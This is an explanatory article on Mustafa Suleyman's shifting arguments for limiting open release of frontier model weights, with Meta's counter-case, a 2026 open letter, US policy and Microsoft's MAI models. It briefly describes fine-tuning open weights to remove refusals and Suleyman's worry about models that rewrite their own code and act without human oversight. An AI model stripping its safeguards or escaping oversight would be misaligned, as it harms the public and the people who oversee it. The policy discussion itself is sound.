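# Mustafa Suleyman on restricting open-source frontier models, from Inflection to Microsoft

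## What Suleyman argued in 2023

Mustafa Suleyman is a British technology executive who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and has led Microsoft AI since March 2024. In 2023, as chief executive of the start-up Inflection AI, he argued that developers could not indefinitely keep publishing their most powerful models for anyone to download. He was referring to much larger models that he expected to follow, not the models of that year. His account of how much larger they would be, and of who would stop their release, changed from one interview to the next.

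### Weights and their release

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and charge customers to send the model questions. They can then log exchanges, refuse requests, close accounts, or quickly repair the model if it does something nobody wanted.

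The developer of an open-weight model posts the model file for people to download. After that, the developer cannot see or stop what people do with their copies, and taking the file down later does not remove them. People can also train their copies further on their own examples (fine-tuning), which is how someone would try to remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

Suleyman, like most people in this debate, calls such models "open source". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase in much the same way, for making a model's architecture and weights public so that anyone can study, modify and build on them. Not everyone accepts this usage. Amanda Brock runs OpenUK, a partner in Meta's release of its Llama 2 model. She wrote in *For AI, Meta's release of Llama 2 is a game changer* that Meta had stopped short of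 full open-sourcing, and she asked for the recipe and the training data as well. The disagreement matters little here, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and commercial use (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*).

Suleyman dropped out of Oxford, helped start a telephone helpline for young Muslims and worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London before founding DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought the company in 2014. He moved to a policy job at Google in 2019 and left in 2022 to start Inflection with LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and researcher Karén Simonyan. By September 2023 Inflection had about 40 staff, more than a billion dollars of investment and a chatbot called Pi. It did not release its models' weights.

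### The argument

He made this argument most fully that September, in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He said that if developers keep open-sourcing "every new generation of frontier models", meaning the models at or near the highest capability of their time, the likely result is "a rapid proliferation of power". Small groups, and perhaps single individuals, would gain abilities that only states have had, and could affect very large numbers of people at once.

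By power, Suleyman meant the ability to get things done, such as operating other software, persuading people or getting other AI systems to do things. Alan Turing's original test judged a machine on what it could say, but Suleyman had proposed a "Modern Turing Test" in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months by running an online business. Someone who downloads a system like that has something close to a staff, and if everybody can download one, he argued, individuals start to have the power of organisations or states.

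Suleyman used social media to explain what would go wrong. In the 1990s, only publishers could reach millions of people, and governments usually licensed and regulated them and could hold them to account for anything egregious. Within about a decade, anybody with a large Twitter following had the same reach without the same accountability. Suleyman thought this had happened for good reasons but had some bad consequences. He expected AI to spread the ability to act in the same way that social media had spread the ability to broadcast.

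Most of his argument about accountability rests on this comparison with social media, which does not fit very well. A social media company can suspend even its loudest users, but nobody has that power over a person running downloaded weights at home, which ought to make open models more worrying than his example suggests. The police can still pursue someone who commits a crime with a model, as they would other criminals. Suleyman showed why no intermediary would be there to prevent the harm, but to show that nobody could answer for it afterwards, he would have needed to argue that the harm would be too large or the culprit too hard to find.

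In October, in a 2023 radio interview that Connecticut Public carried, he put the thought in terms of file size. The interviewer asked whether one person might come to have the powers of surveillance for which a government now needs a million people in an intelligence agency. "That is unfortunately correct," he said. Power was becoming "compressed": image generators had squeezed every picture on the open web into a two-gigabyte file that anybody could get. (An image model does not literally store the pictures, but he was right that the file is small and easy to copy.)

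Suleyman distinguished misuse, where people with bad intentions use a model to do harm at scale, from autonomy, where a model sets its own goals, rewrites its own code and acts without human oversight. He agreed with Wiblin that misuse was the problem of the next couple of years. He put autonomy about a decade away, but said he meant "medium term" rather than a precise figure.

Wiblin pointed out that Inflection was building one of the world's largest supercomputers while Suleyman, its chief executive, wrote about buying time, and asked whether the company was speeding up a dangerous race. Suleyman replied that a training run of that size was not dangerous in itself, because the main threat to the nation-state came from the spread of power. He described centralised power as a different but "equally bad" threat, since it could lead to authoritarianism. On this view, the danger begins when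 a model becomes available to everybody, and a developer can keep training larger models as long as it keeps control of them. This view suited Inflection's interests, and Suleyman admitted the conflict.

Suleyman did not always keep open source separate from the problem of autonomy, though. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he said he would worry about a model that could improve itself by modifying its own code, then turned immediately to open source. He said that only 20 organisations could train really powerful models at the time, and raised the prospect of 200 million people being able to do so within a decade. Here open release also worsens the autonomy problem, because it increases the number of people who might build a self-improving model.

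### Which models he meant

Suleyman told Wiblin that he "clearly wasn't talking about today's models" but about models "two or three or maybe four orders of magnitude" larger, or 100 to 10,000 times their size. He seems to have been measuring size by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model.

Suleyman thought the release of Llama 2 added almost no danger beyond what people could already do without it, which specialists call marginal risk. He argued that information about biological and chemical weapons was already all over the web, and that developers could make misuse harder by removing it from the training data and training the model to refuse. Wiblin had said that undoing such training was trivial once the weights were public. Suleyman thought it would be "pretty hard", though he was not completely sure. He said of Llama 2 and similar models, "I think it's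 actually good that they're out there." He also thought open release had improved the safety debate, because people could try the models and argue about real limitations instead of theoretical ones.

Wiblin then worried about the precedent, and said that restrictions on open-sourcing would have to start now, in anticipation of stronger models. "I think that's totally correct," Suleyman answered. So he was content with Llama 2 but also wanted to start restricting open-sourcing, and quoting only his remark about Llama 2 makes him sound more relaxed than he was.

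It is harder to pin down when Suleyman expected the dangerous models to arrive. The remark that had caused the trouble was a Twitter post in which he wrote, "Left unchecked, naive open source - in 20 yrs time - will almost certainly cause catastrophe". Zach Stein-Perlman quoted it in a list of Suleyman's 2023 posts, in a forum thread begun by Leong (2023), *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?*. Stein-Perlman doesn't give the exact date, but Suleyman recalled the post to Wiblin in nearly the same words, so he must have written it before their September interview.

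Suleyman's forecasts in the interview imply a date much earlier than 2043, twenty years from 2023. He expected developers to be training models 1,000 times larger within three years, and Inflection alone to reach 100 times the current frontier within 18 months. On those forecasts, the frontier would enter the range that worried him early in 2025 and be well inside it by the autumn of 2026. *The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay he wrote with the political scientist Ian Bremmer for Foreign Affairs, put the growth in training compute at a factor of ten every year, a rate that would bring even the fourth order of magnitude by 2027. He expected open models to trail the frontier by two or three years. Even with that lag, they would reach the range well over a decade before 2043.

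The other milestones Suleyman named around that time were also early. He thought an AI could plausibly pass the Modern Turing Test within two years, with minor human oversight. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he said that developers would be "welcoming government in" once models were 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time, though he was talking about regulation in general, not open release.

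In the interview, Suleyman quoted the post and then explained it in terms of model size, as if the two were one claim. They could be reconciled if the 20 years referred to when the catastrophe would happen and the orders of magnitude to when the models that would make it possible would arrive, but he never said so. The size figure deserves more weight because he gave it when asked to explain himself, while the 20 years came in a single line on Twitter.

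Size is also an awkward trigger for restrictions. Suleyman told Wiblin that OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters (roughly, its weights), and that people were now getting similar ability from models with 1.5 or 2 billion. A limit on parameters would miss those smaller models. A limit on training compute would miss fewer, since by his account the total compute had not fallen nearly as much. He recognized the problem in another post on Stein-Perlman's list, writing that if powerful models got much smaller, they would "proliferate far and wide", which he called "the containment problem in a nutshell".

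### The rules he wanted

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Suleyman named no law that would limit open release and no threshold at which one would apply. He repeated someone else's comparison of the idea to stopping rain by catching it in your hands, called it "a very good rebuttal" and said that limiting release was of course "insanely hard". He claimed only that people needed to discuss it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reviewed developers and jurisdictions and still found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly.

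He was more definite when Wiblin asked which commitments should bind every major laboratory in the United States and Britain. He proposed audits of scale, which would require developers to disclose the size of their latest models. He also wanted a framework for harmful capabilities, so that no model could make it easier for non-specialists to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and a ban on using models for electioneering.

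These proposals would have done little to restrict open models. An audit of scale would have covered Meta as easily as Inflection, but it would only have measured scale, leaving the developer free to publish the model. The ban on electioneering would hardly have affected open models, as Suleyman acknowledged. He said that Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion were already out, that people would certainly use them in campaigns, and that he was mainly asking large providers to forbid electioneering in their terms of service.

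The capability framework is the one that could restrict open release, depending on which version of the model the examiners test. If they test it as the developer ships it, with its refusals intact, an open model can pass as readily as a closed one. If they first let a skilled team try to remove the refusals, a capable open model might fail where the same model kept on a company's servers would pass. The framework would then limit open release in effect, though not explicitly. Suleyman did not say which version he meant. Given his belief that safeguards would be hard to remove, he may not have thought the choice important.

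He went further in proposing to Axios that powerful AI systems require a government licence. He cited aviation, where "an extremely strict licensing regime" had made aircraft remarkably safe. A licence could easily restrict what the developer does with the weights, though he did not mention such a condition. He also told Axios that people would be able to keep control even of a fully open model on the web, because the internet is "quite a well-policed environment". That is difficult to reconcile with his warning, which is much less urgent if the authorities can police an open model once it is online.

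### The essay and the book

Suleyman's essay with Bremmer, dated 16 August 2023, does propose a way to restrict open-source models. They noted how easily models spread. Meta's first Llama model had leaked to the internet within days of its debut, and they expected open versions of leading models to appear two or three years after the originals. They wrote that open-source proliferation makes it more likely that criminals, state-sponsored groups and "lone wolves" will turn AI into a weapon. They therefore proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board with responsibility for open-source AI, modelled on the body through which central bankers and finance ministries watch for financial crises. If someone uploads "an extremely dangerous model", the board must be able to take it down or direct national authorities to do so. "Some level of online censorship will be necessary," they wrote. They also wanted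 China and the United States to work together to build safety constraints into open-source software, and they expected governments to need licensing and safety testing within a few years.

This is far more than Suleyman offered Wiblin a few weeks later, but a takedown order would come after the upload, when copies already exist. Suleyman and Bremmer concede in the essay that governments can do little to stop models from spreading once trained, and they warn that one "breakout" model would be enough to wreak havoc. By that standard, the board would act too late. Licensing and testing before release would come in time, but the essay mentions them in a single sentence and does not connect them to open models. It also does not define "extremely dangerous".

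In *The Coming Wave*, published in the first week of September 2023, Suleyman and Bhaskar treat openness as an obstacle to containment but do not separately call for limits on open release. They define containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". They argue that humanity has to find a "narrow path" between openness and closure, with catastrophe on one side and a surveillance state on the other. In reading notes on the book, Gervet lists researchers' habit of publishing freely among the incentives that drive the technology forward, alongside profit, national rivalry and ego. *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman* quotes the bluntest line, "Democratizing access necessarily means democratizing risk," from the tenth chapter.

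The last chapter sets out ten steps towards containment, including safety research, audits, international treaties, and slowing development at choke points such as advanced chips. None is a rule about publishing weights. The closest is the step on government, in which Suleyman wants states to license developers of advanced AI and require more of them as their systems become more capable. Readers could infer a limit on open release from this, but he does not state one.

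Inflection itself said less about open models than Suleyman, its chief executive. The UK government had asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, and Inflection responded with *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), dated 30 October. It covers testing before launch, the security of Inflection's own weights, and a safety team that monitors for abuse around the clock and can block users, which only a company running its own model can do. The policy does not discuss open release by other developers, but it justifies guarding weights on the grounds that leaked models "can be easily repurposed for malicious purposes". In September, Suleyman had told Wiblin that recovering dangerous capabilities from an open model would be pretty hard. Both statements can be true if "repurposed" includes misusing a model with its safeguards still in place,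 but the policy does not specify what kind of misuse it means.

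## The case for open release, and his replies

Suleyman's opponents largely agree with him that AI will give great power to whoever has it. They fear a future in which a handful of companies own it and everyone else rents it. Meta made this case most prominently, and a limit on open release would have affected its models first.

### Meta's argument

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his fullest early case for open release in July 2024, in an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He published it alongside Llama 3.1, which he considered competitive with the best closed models. He compared AI models to operating systems. Large companies had each built a closed version of Unix, but the open system Linux overtook them because developers could change it freely and run it cheaply. He expected open models to win for the same reasons. He also argued that a business could train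 an open model on its own data without sending that data to a supplier, and that no supplier could later change the terms.

Zuckerberg acknowledged that open release served Meta's interests. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on a competitor again. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so it gave up little by publishing them.

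On safety, Zuckerberg separated accidents from deliberate harm. He thought openness helped with accidents because many more people could examine a model and find its faults. For deliberate harm, he argued that if everybody has similar models, governments and big companies can run them on far more hardware than a criminal can, so "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors". He also did not think that closing American models would keep them from China, since spies could steal weights that fit on a thumb drive.

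Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter. In October 2023 he told the physicist Max Tegmark on Twitter that if campaigns about AI's dangers succeeded, they would lead to a catastrophe in which "a small number of companies will control AI". He expected people to soon get most of their information through AI assistants, and thought democracy and cultural diversity would suffer if a few firms supplied all the assistants.

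Meta has since become more selective. In Meta's statement *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025), Zuckerberg still wanted to share the benefits of very advanced AI as broadly as possible, but wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Its next big model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 as a proprietary model, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

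Meta released the first of these, a group of models called Muse Glimmer that are small enough to run on a laptop, on 10 August. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, and that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay against leaving powerful AI to a handful of companies. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether releases met them.

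Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, followed on 15 October. Meta announced it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta had by then launched a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary. Meta gave away its best model in 2024, but it no longer opens every new generation of its frontier models, which is the practice Suleyman objected to. This doesn't show that Zuckerberg now agrees with Suleyman, because a company can hold a model back to make money as well as to prevent harm.

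### The letter of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Parts of the US government wanted to respond with restrictions. In 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access to their models without a licence. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted less regulation killed these plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), but some of them had since left. In June 2026 an interagency panel had approved listing the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms, but the administration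 held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter against restricting open-weight models. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, names Nvidia and Microsoft as its leaders, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, shared the letter from his own account. Because it was signed by organisations rather than individuals, it is evidence of Microsoft's position but not of Suleyman's.

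Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Google and OpenAI abstained at first but signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's page for *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories. Apple and Anthropic are not on that list. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

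The signatories argue, without mentioning China, that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training one from scratch, and can reserve expensive frontier models for problems that need them. They say rival developers, chipmakers and cloud companies then have to compete, which lowers prices. They also say customers keep control of their data and whatever they teach the model, and can switch providers.

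On security, the signatories write that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and repair weaknesses first. Closed models can also fail or be breached, and outsiders may not be able to tell. If the whole economy depends on two or three of them, each becomes a single point of failure. More people would test open models and find their faults, as has happened with open-source software. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique, and want targeted legal remedies when it is done unlawfully.

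The signatories concede an important point, that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them on release and can hardly trace or undo what other people make of them. This concern is consistent with Suleyman's view, but the signatories conclude that governments should support open models with computing power and shared datasets and avoid "premature restrictions". They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

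The letter's effect is hard to judge. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in the same week, officials were already praising open models while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by covert distillation, and that the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions over such copying. In August the White House settled on a voluntary scheme that lets companies submit closed models for review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the scheme does not restrict open models once they are released.

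Since then, US officials and lawmakers have put more pressure on users and suppliers of Chinese models than on publication itself. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill that would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them, and a Senate proposal that would keep the models and their derivatives out of the Defense Department. In November officials discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, but had still taken no punitive action against its developers, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee concluded in a joint report that the United States had no open-weight alternative competitive on price and performance,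 and their first recommendation was to build one.

### Too many hands or too few

Suleyman made his replies in 2023, before Zuckerberg's essay or the letter, but the arguments were already familiar and he answered most of them. He agreed that concentrated power was dangerous, calling it "equally bad", and a limit on open release moves power towards the companies exempt from it. To justify the limit, he therefore has to show that the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it adds. He didn't try to measure either. Instead, he proposed that the state oversee the remaining companies through audits and licences, which helps only if the state is trustworthy and able to keep up.

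His disagreement with Zuckerberg is ultimately about whether a strong defender can stop a weak attacker who has the same tools, which probably depends on the kind of attack. A software company that finds a flaw with AI can repair it for every customer at once, and its greater computing power lets it search harder than a lone criminal. Disease is harder to defend against. In a post for Anthropic on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he would not endorse the letter's claim about defenders. He worried that a capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The defender's extra computing power would not help in time against such an attack. Amodei sells closed models too, but that does not make the asymmetry he describes any less real, and Zuckerberg's argument does not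 adequately address it.

Outside scrutiny is less disputed, since Suleyman himself had said that open release improved the safety debate. But Seger and colleagues pointed out a weakness in the comparison with open-source software in 2023. When someone finds a bug in ordinary software, the maintainers can usually write a fix and distribute it. A fault in a trained model is harder to fix, and nobody can make people replace their old copies, so bad actors can keep the faulty version.

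### Today's models and tomorrow's

Much of the disagreement between Suleyman and his critics disappears once they specify which models they mean. He was happy for Llama 2 to be public. Amodei likewise calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and the signatories object only to restrictions that come too early. The two sides still disagree about how to tell when restrictions are needed.

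Some researchers answer that advocates of a limit must first show that open release carries a marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues explain how to assess that risk. They say an analyst should identify the threat, establish how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences work, and then determine what the open model adds. The analyst should also judge how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found most earlier studies of misuse incomplete by this standard. For example, a study that shows a model explaining how to make a pathogen proves little unless it also shows that a search engine would not have done as well. They did accept that open image generators had made it easier to produce sexual pictures of people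 without their consent.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reached a similar view in a July 2024 report to the president. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed indicators, and be ready to act.

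Suleyman's verdict on Llama 2 was also a judgement of marginal risk. He disagrees with these researchers about timing, since he wanted restrictions to start before the dangerous models arrived. He has a good reason, because if a government waits for "real and demonstrated harms", the model that causes them will already be on thousands of computers. Small marginal risks can also accumulate. Each release may add only a little risk to the one before, and each one raises the baseline for judging the next, so a long series of releases that look harmless could lead to a total risk that nobody would have accepted all at once. On the other hand, anyone can imagine a future model dangerous enough to justify any rule, and the orders of magnitude Suleyman gave are not evidence about what such a model would do.

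Testing each model before release is the obvious compromise between these positions, and it is the core of what Seger and colleagues proposed. They held that most open release is beneficial but that some highly capable models will be too risky to open, at least at first. They said the tests must cover what a model could do after others fine-tune it, as well as what it does as released. Suleyman had left this point open in his own proposal for a framework on harmful capabilities. If a model fails, the developer can still give vetted researchers deeper access, or release it in stages and monitor the effects. They also asked standards bodies and open-source developers to help define which parts of a model to release and when, and called on governments to step in where the stakes are high enough.

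This is a much better proposal than anything Suleyman offered Wiblin. It turns his worry about future models into a decision somebody could make about a particular one, and it meets part of the demand for evidence, because the test produces some. It doesn't settle how much danger is too much. In his post, Amodei asks for something close to it, mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with the results used to judge whether there is extra risk. That is consistent with both Suleyman's position and the letter, although the letter does not include it.

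### Whether anyone could enforce a limit

Suleyman had conceded that limiting release was "insanely hard", and the letter's description of released weights supports this. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Advanced chips are one such chokepoint. On 19 November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Such a rule may slow a model's training, but it does not affect what the developer does with the weights afterwards.

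A government could enforce a rule about publication against developers within its reach. That looked reasonable in 2023, when Suleyman put the number of organisations able to train really powerful models at about 20. It looks much weaker now that Moonshot can publish from Beijing. If Washington stopped Meta from opening Muse Spark, American businesses that wanted an open model could download Kimi instead. A ban on those downloads would still not reach the people Suleyman was worried about. Amodei made this point against a ban on Chinese models, saying that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Zuckerberg also opposes restricting foreign open models, and would rather remove the hurdles facing American ones.

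Suleyman's best reply is in his essay with Ian Bremmer, where he wanted China and the United States to build safety constraints into open-source software together. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China has its own reasons to want it. Without some such agreement, a national limit would at most cause a delay, and this objection to Suleyman's position has gained the most force since 2023.

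### Who gains from the argument

Inflection did not release its model weights, so a limit on open release would have burdened its competitors but not its own product. Suleyman told Wiblin that he had "a total conflict of interest". In July 2026, David Sacks, an outside adviser on AI to the White House, accused the large closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies proposed a new way to ban open models.

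The signatories have interests of their own. Forlini doubts nearly everybody's professed motives in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, whoever makes the models. Companies such as Replit, which sells an AI coding service but trains no models, want cheap models to build on. DoorDash, another signatory, had already received a letter from congressional investigators because it routes some internal work through Kimi. Microsoft rents out computers through its cloud business, Azure, and The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* argues that a wide choice of models keeps customers there and reduces what Microsoft pays OpenAI and Anthropic.

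Every side has money at stake, so their motives don't show who is right. Financial interest is still a reason to discount claims made without evidence, and Suleyman's claim about which future models would be too dangerous was largely unsupported. An executive with a conflict of interest can reasonably propose a limit, but shouldn't be the one to set the threshold or run the test.

Some safety advocates complained of the opposite, that Suleyman was too easy on companies like his own. When Wiblin asked him about Inflection's supercomputer, he answered that the danger lay in the spread of power, which these critics thought was a convenient excuse for building it. They pointed out that a company that sells access to a model also spreads much of its power, even if it keeps the weights. They also thought a chief executive who took the risk seriously would at least try to arrange a slowdown among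 the four or five leading developers. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, criticized Meta in a similar way in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he asked what made the company think anyone could control a vastly smarter system, and that he called on governments to help pause advanced development.

Suleyman can fairly say that selling access to a model differs from giving away its weights, because the seller can still cut people off. His other defence, that the models would get built whether or not Inflection took part, is weaker because Meta could make the same argument for publishing them.

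## What he has said and done at Microsoft

Microsoft hired Suleyman in March 2024 to run a new unit, Microsoft AI, which would manage its consumer AI products and develop its own models. Microsoft was already distributing open models before he arrived, so that practice is not evidence of his views. It had offered Llama 2 through Azure, its cloud business, since Meta released the model, and it had published weights from Phi, its own family of small models.

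### The first two years

Microsoft could not have published a frontier model of its own at that point, even if Suleyman had wanted it to. It had invested in OpenAI since 2019, and its contract with OpenAI limited the models it could train independently. nextgengadgetsai's *Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that draws on his VentureBeat interview, describes the limit as a threshold of training compute. A revised agreement removed the limit in October 2025, and Suleyman then set up a team to pursue what he calls "humanist superintelligence". The lack of a large open model from Microsoft in his first 19 months is therefore weak evidence about his views.

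He also seems to have said little in public about open release during those two years, even in January 2025, when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and the industry argued about open models. He may have lost interest in the subject, or found it awkward because Microsoft sells access to open models.

His unit published one large set of weights, MAI-DS-R1, a version of R1 that it had trained further and released in April 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. The wiki entry *MAI (Microsoft)* on systems-analysis.ru gives its size as 671 billion parameters and treats it as the main exception to a family of otherwise closed models. By the standard of marginal risk, this release hardly counts against Suleyman's 2023 position, because anyone could already download R1 and Microsoft's additional training was partly meant to make it safer.

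The way his staff made the model is more awkward for him, because he had told Wiblin that it would be "pretty hard" to undo a model's safety training once the weights were public. About three months after R1 came out, his staff had retrained it to answer questions on subjects it had avoided, such as those the Chinese government censors. However, political evasions are not the same as refusals to help with weapons, and Microsoft has far more skill and hardware than most people who download a model.

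In August 2025, the unit introduced MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained from scratch. Microsoft let the public test the model but did not release its weights.

### Against copied models

Suleyman's first clear public criticism of cheap open models, in May 2026, was about quality. Companies alarmed by their AI bills were looking at Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, and he told Semafor he thought that was a bad idea because of distillation. "You've basically stuffed your model full of somebody else's knowledge," he said, adding that this shortcut often led to a dead end.

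The article supplies the reasoning, much of it apparently the reporter's own. The big laboratories don't publish their training data, so a company that copies a model's answers can't know what the model's makers chose to emphasise. Distillation can work well for a small model with a narrow job, but models built this way would eventually fall behind across a wide range of tasks. The reporter concluded that free models were no real alternative for the most useful work.

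Suleyman has banned distillation in his own unit. He told Semafor in another interview that he would not let Microsoft distil from existing models, and Gizmodo quotes his claim to have trained a new model "with absolutely zero distillation". Gizmodo saw this as a sales pitch to corporate lawyers. A business that cannot trace where its model's abilities came from may worry about future copyright claims, and Microsoft can offer it a model with a documented history.

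None of these objections concerns the proliferation of power. If anything, the idea that open models are bound to fall behind should have reassured Suleyman in 2023, when he worried about them catching up. Distillation, however, does raise a problem for his 2023 argument, which relied heavily on the difference between selling access to a model and giving it away. Semafor describes distillation as the way Chinese firms such as DeepSeek made free versions of American frontier models. If that is right, selling access to a model is enough to let some of its capability pass to an open model, even if the laboratory keeps the weights private.

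Microsoft has avoided distillation less strictly than Suleyman has. Its researchers had trained Phi models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. In July 2026 Microsoft led the open letter whose signatories defended distillation as part of "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies", as quoted in The Decoder. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since he thinks distillation makes worse general-purpose models and the signatories think it should be legal. But a customer who had listened to him in May might have been surprised when Microsoft defended it in July.

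The company was also open to using the models he had warned about. Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (16 June 2026) reported that Microsoft was considering a version of DeepSeek, run on Microsoft's own servers, as a cheaper option in Copilot Cowork, a tool that carries out office tasks for business customers. Microsoft was about to charge those customers by usage, which gave them a reason to want cheaper models. The report does not attribute the idea to Suleyman.

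### Weights that customers can tune

On 2 June, in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) announced seven models from his unit, for reasoning, coding, images, speech and transcription. The flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, was a medium-sized reasoning model that testers preferred to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in Microsoft's blind comparisons. He promised that developers would be able to use the models through outside services such as OpenRouter, Fireworks and Baseten, as well as through Microsoft's platform, Foundry. He also wrote that developers would be able to adjust a model's weights themselves, which Microsoft had not allowed before.

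That offer lets customers tune a model without receiving its weights. The customer supplies examples or a graded task, and the host's computers adjust the weights and then run the tuned model. A malicious customer might use this process to weaken the model's refusals, but the host can screen the training examples, watch how people use the tuned model and switch it off, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

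Microsoft's version of this service, Frontier Tuning, uses more than simple examples. It places a model in a simulated version of a company's work, such as filling in spreadsheets to that company's standards, and rewards it for doing the job well. Suleyman reported that a model tuned for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and was up to ten times more efficient. He told customers they would be "building your own model", that they would control it, and that whatever they taught it would stay theirs.

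Microsoft even agreed to let the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, own a medical model that the two will build together. The model will run first in the clinic's own systems, and other organisations will get access through Foundry once the partners have validated it. So Suleyman is willing to let an outside institution control a powerful model if Microsoft knows who the institution is, which is much more restrictive than letting everybody download it.

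In practice, access was narrower still. According to a systems-analysis.ru entry from about August, MAI-Thinking-1 was in private preview on Foundry, the coding model was available through GitHub Copilot, and people could not download the weights of most current MAI models.

Suleyman closed his June announcement with a pledge about humanist superintelligence, his name for very advanced AI that serves people without replacing them. He wrote that such systems must stay "accountable to human oversight" and subordinate to human goals, and that people "must always remain in control". He didn't discuss weights there, but a developer who publishes weights can't guarantee any of this, since somebody else can retrain the model for other goals and run it without oversight. If he means the pledge to cover every copy of a model, it rules out open release until safeguards can survive retraining, but he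 may mean it to cover only the systems Microsoft runs.

### The Nikkei Asia interview

On 30 July 2026, six days after the open letter, Nikkei Asia published the interview in which Suleyman said that Microsoft might release open weights itself. The most detailed accounts are in Chinese. 观察者网's *真慕了，微软高管琢磨：要不我们也学中国开放吧？* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha, has a headline about an envious Microsoft executive wondering whether to copy China. 杨's *AI战略或将转向，报道：中国AI崛起下，微软考虑支持“开放权重”AI模型*, for the financial site Wallstreetcn, includes most of the same answers but does not name the interviewer. Both outlets translated Suleyman's remarks, so the substance is more certain than the wording.

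The interviewer asked whether Microsoft could give businesses an alternative that matched Chinese open-weight models on trust, price and performance. Suleyman said this was possible and that Microsoft was thinking about it. Both accounts take his answer to mean that Microsoft was considering open weights for some MAI models. They also say that all the MAI models so far had been closed. They presumably exclude MAI-DS-R1 because DeepSeek built the original model.

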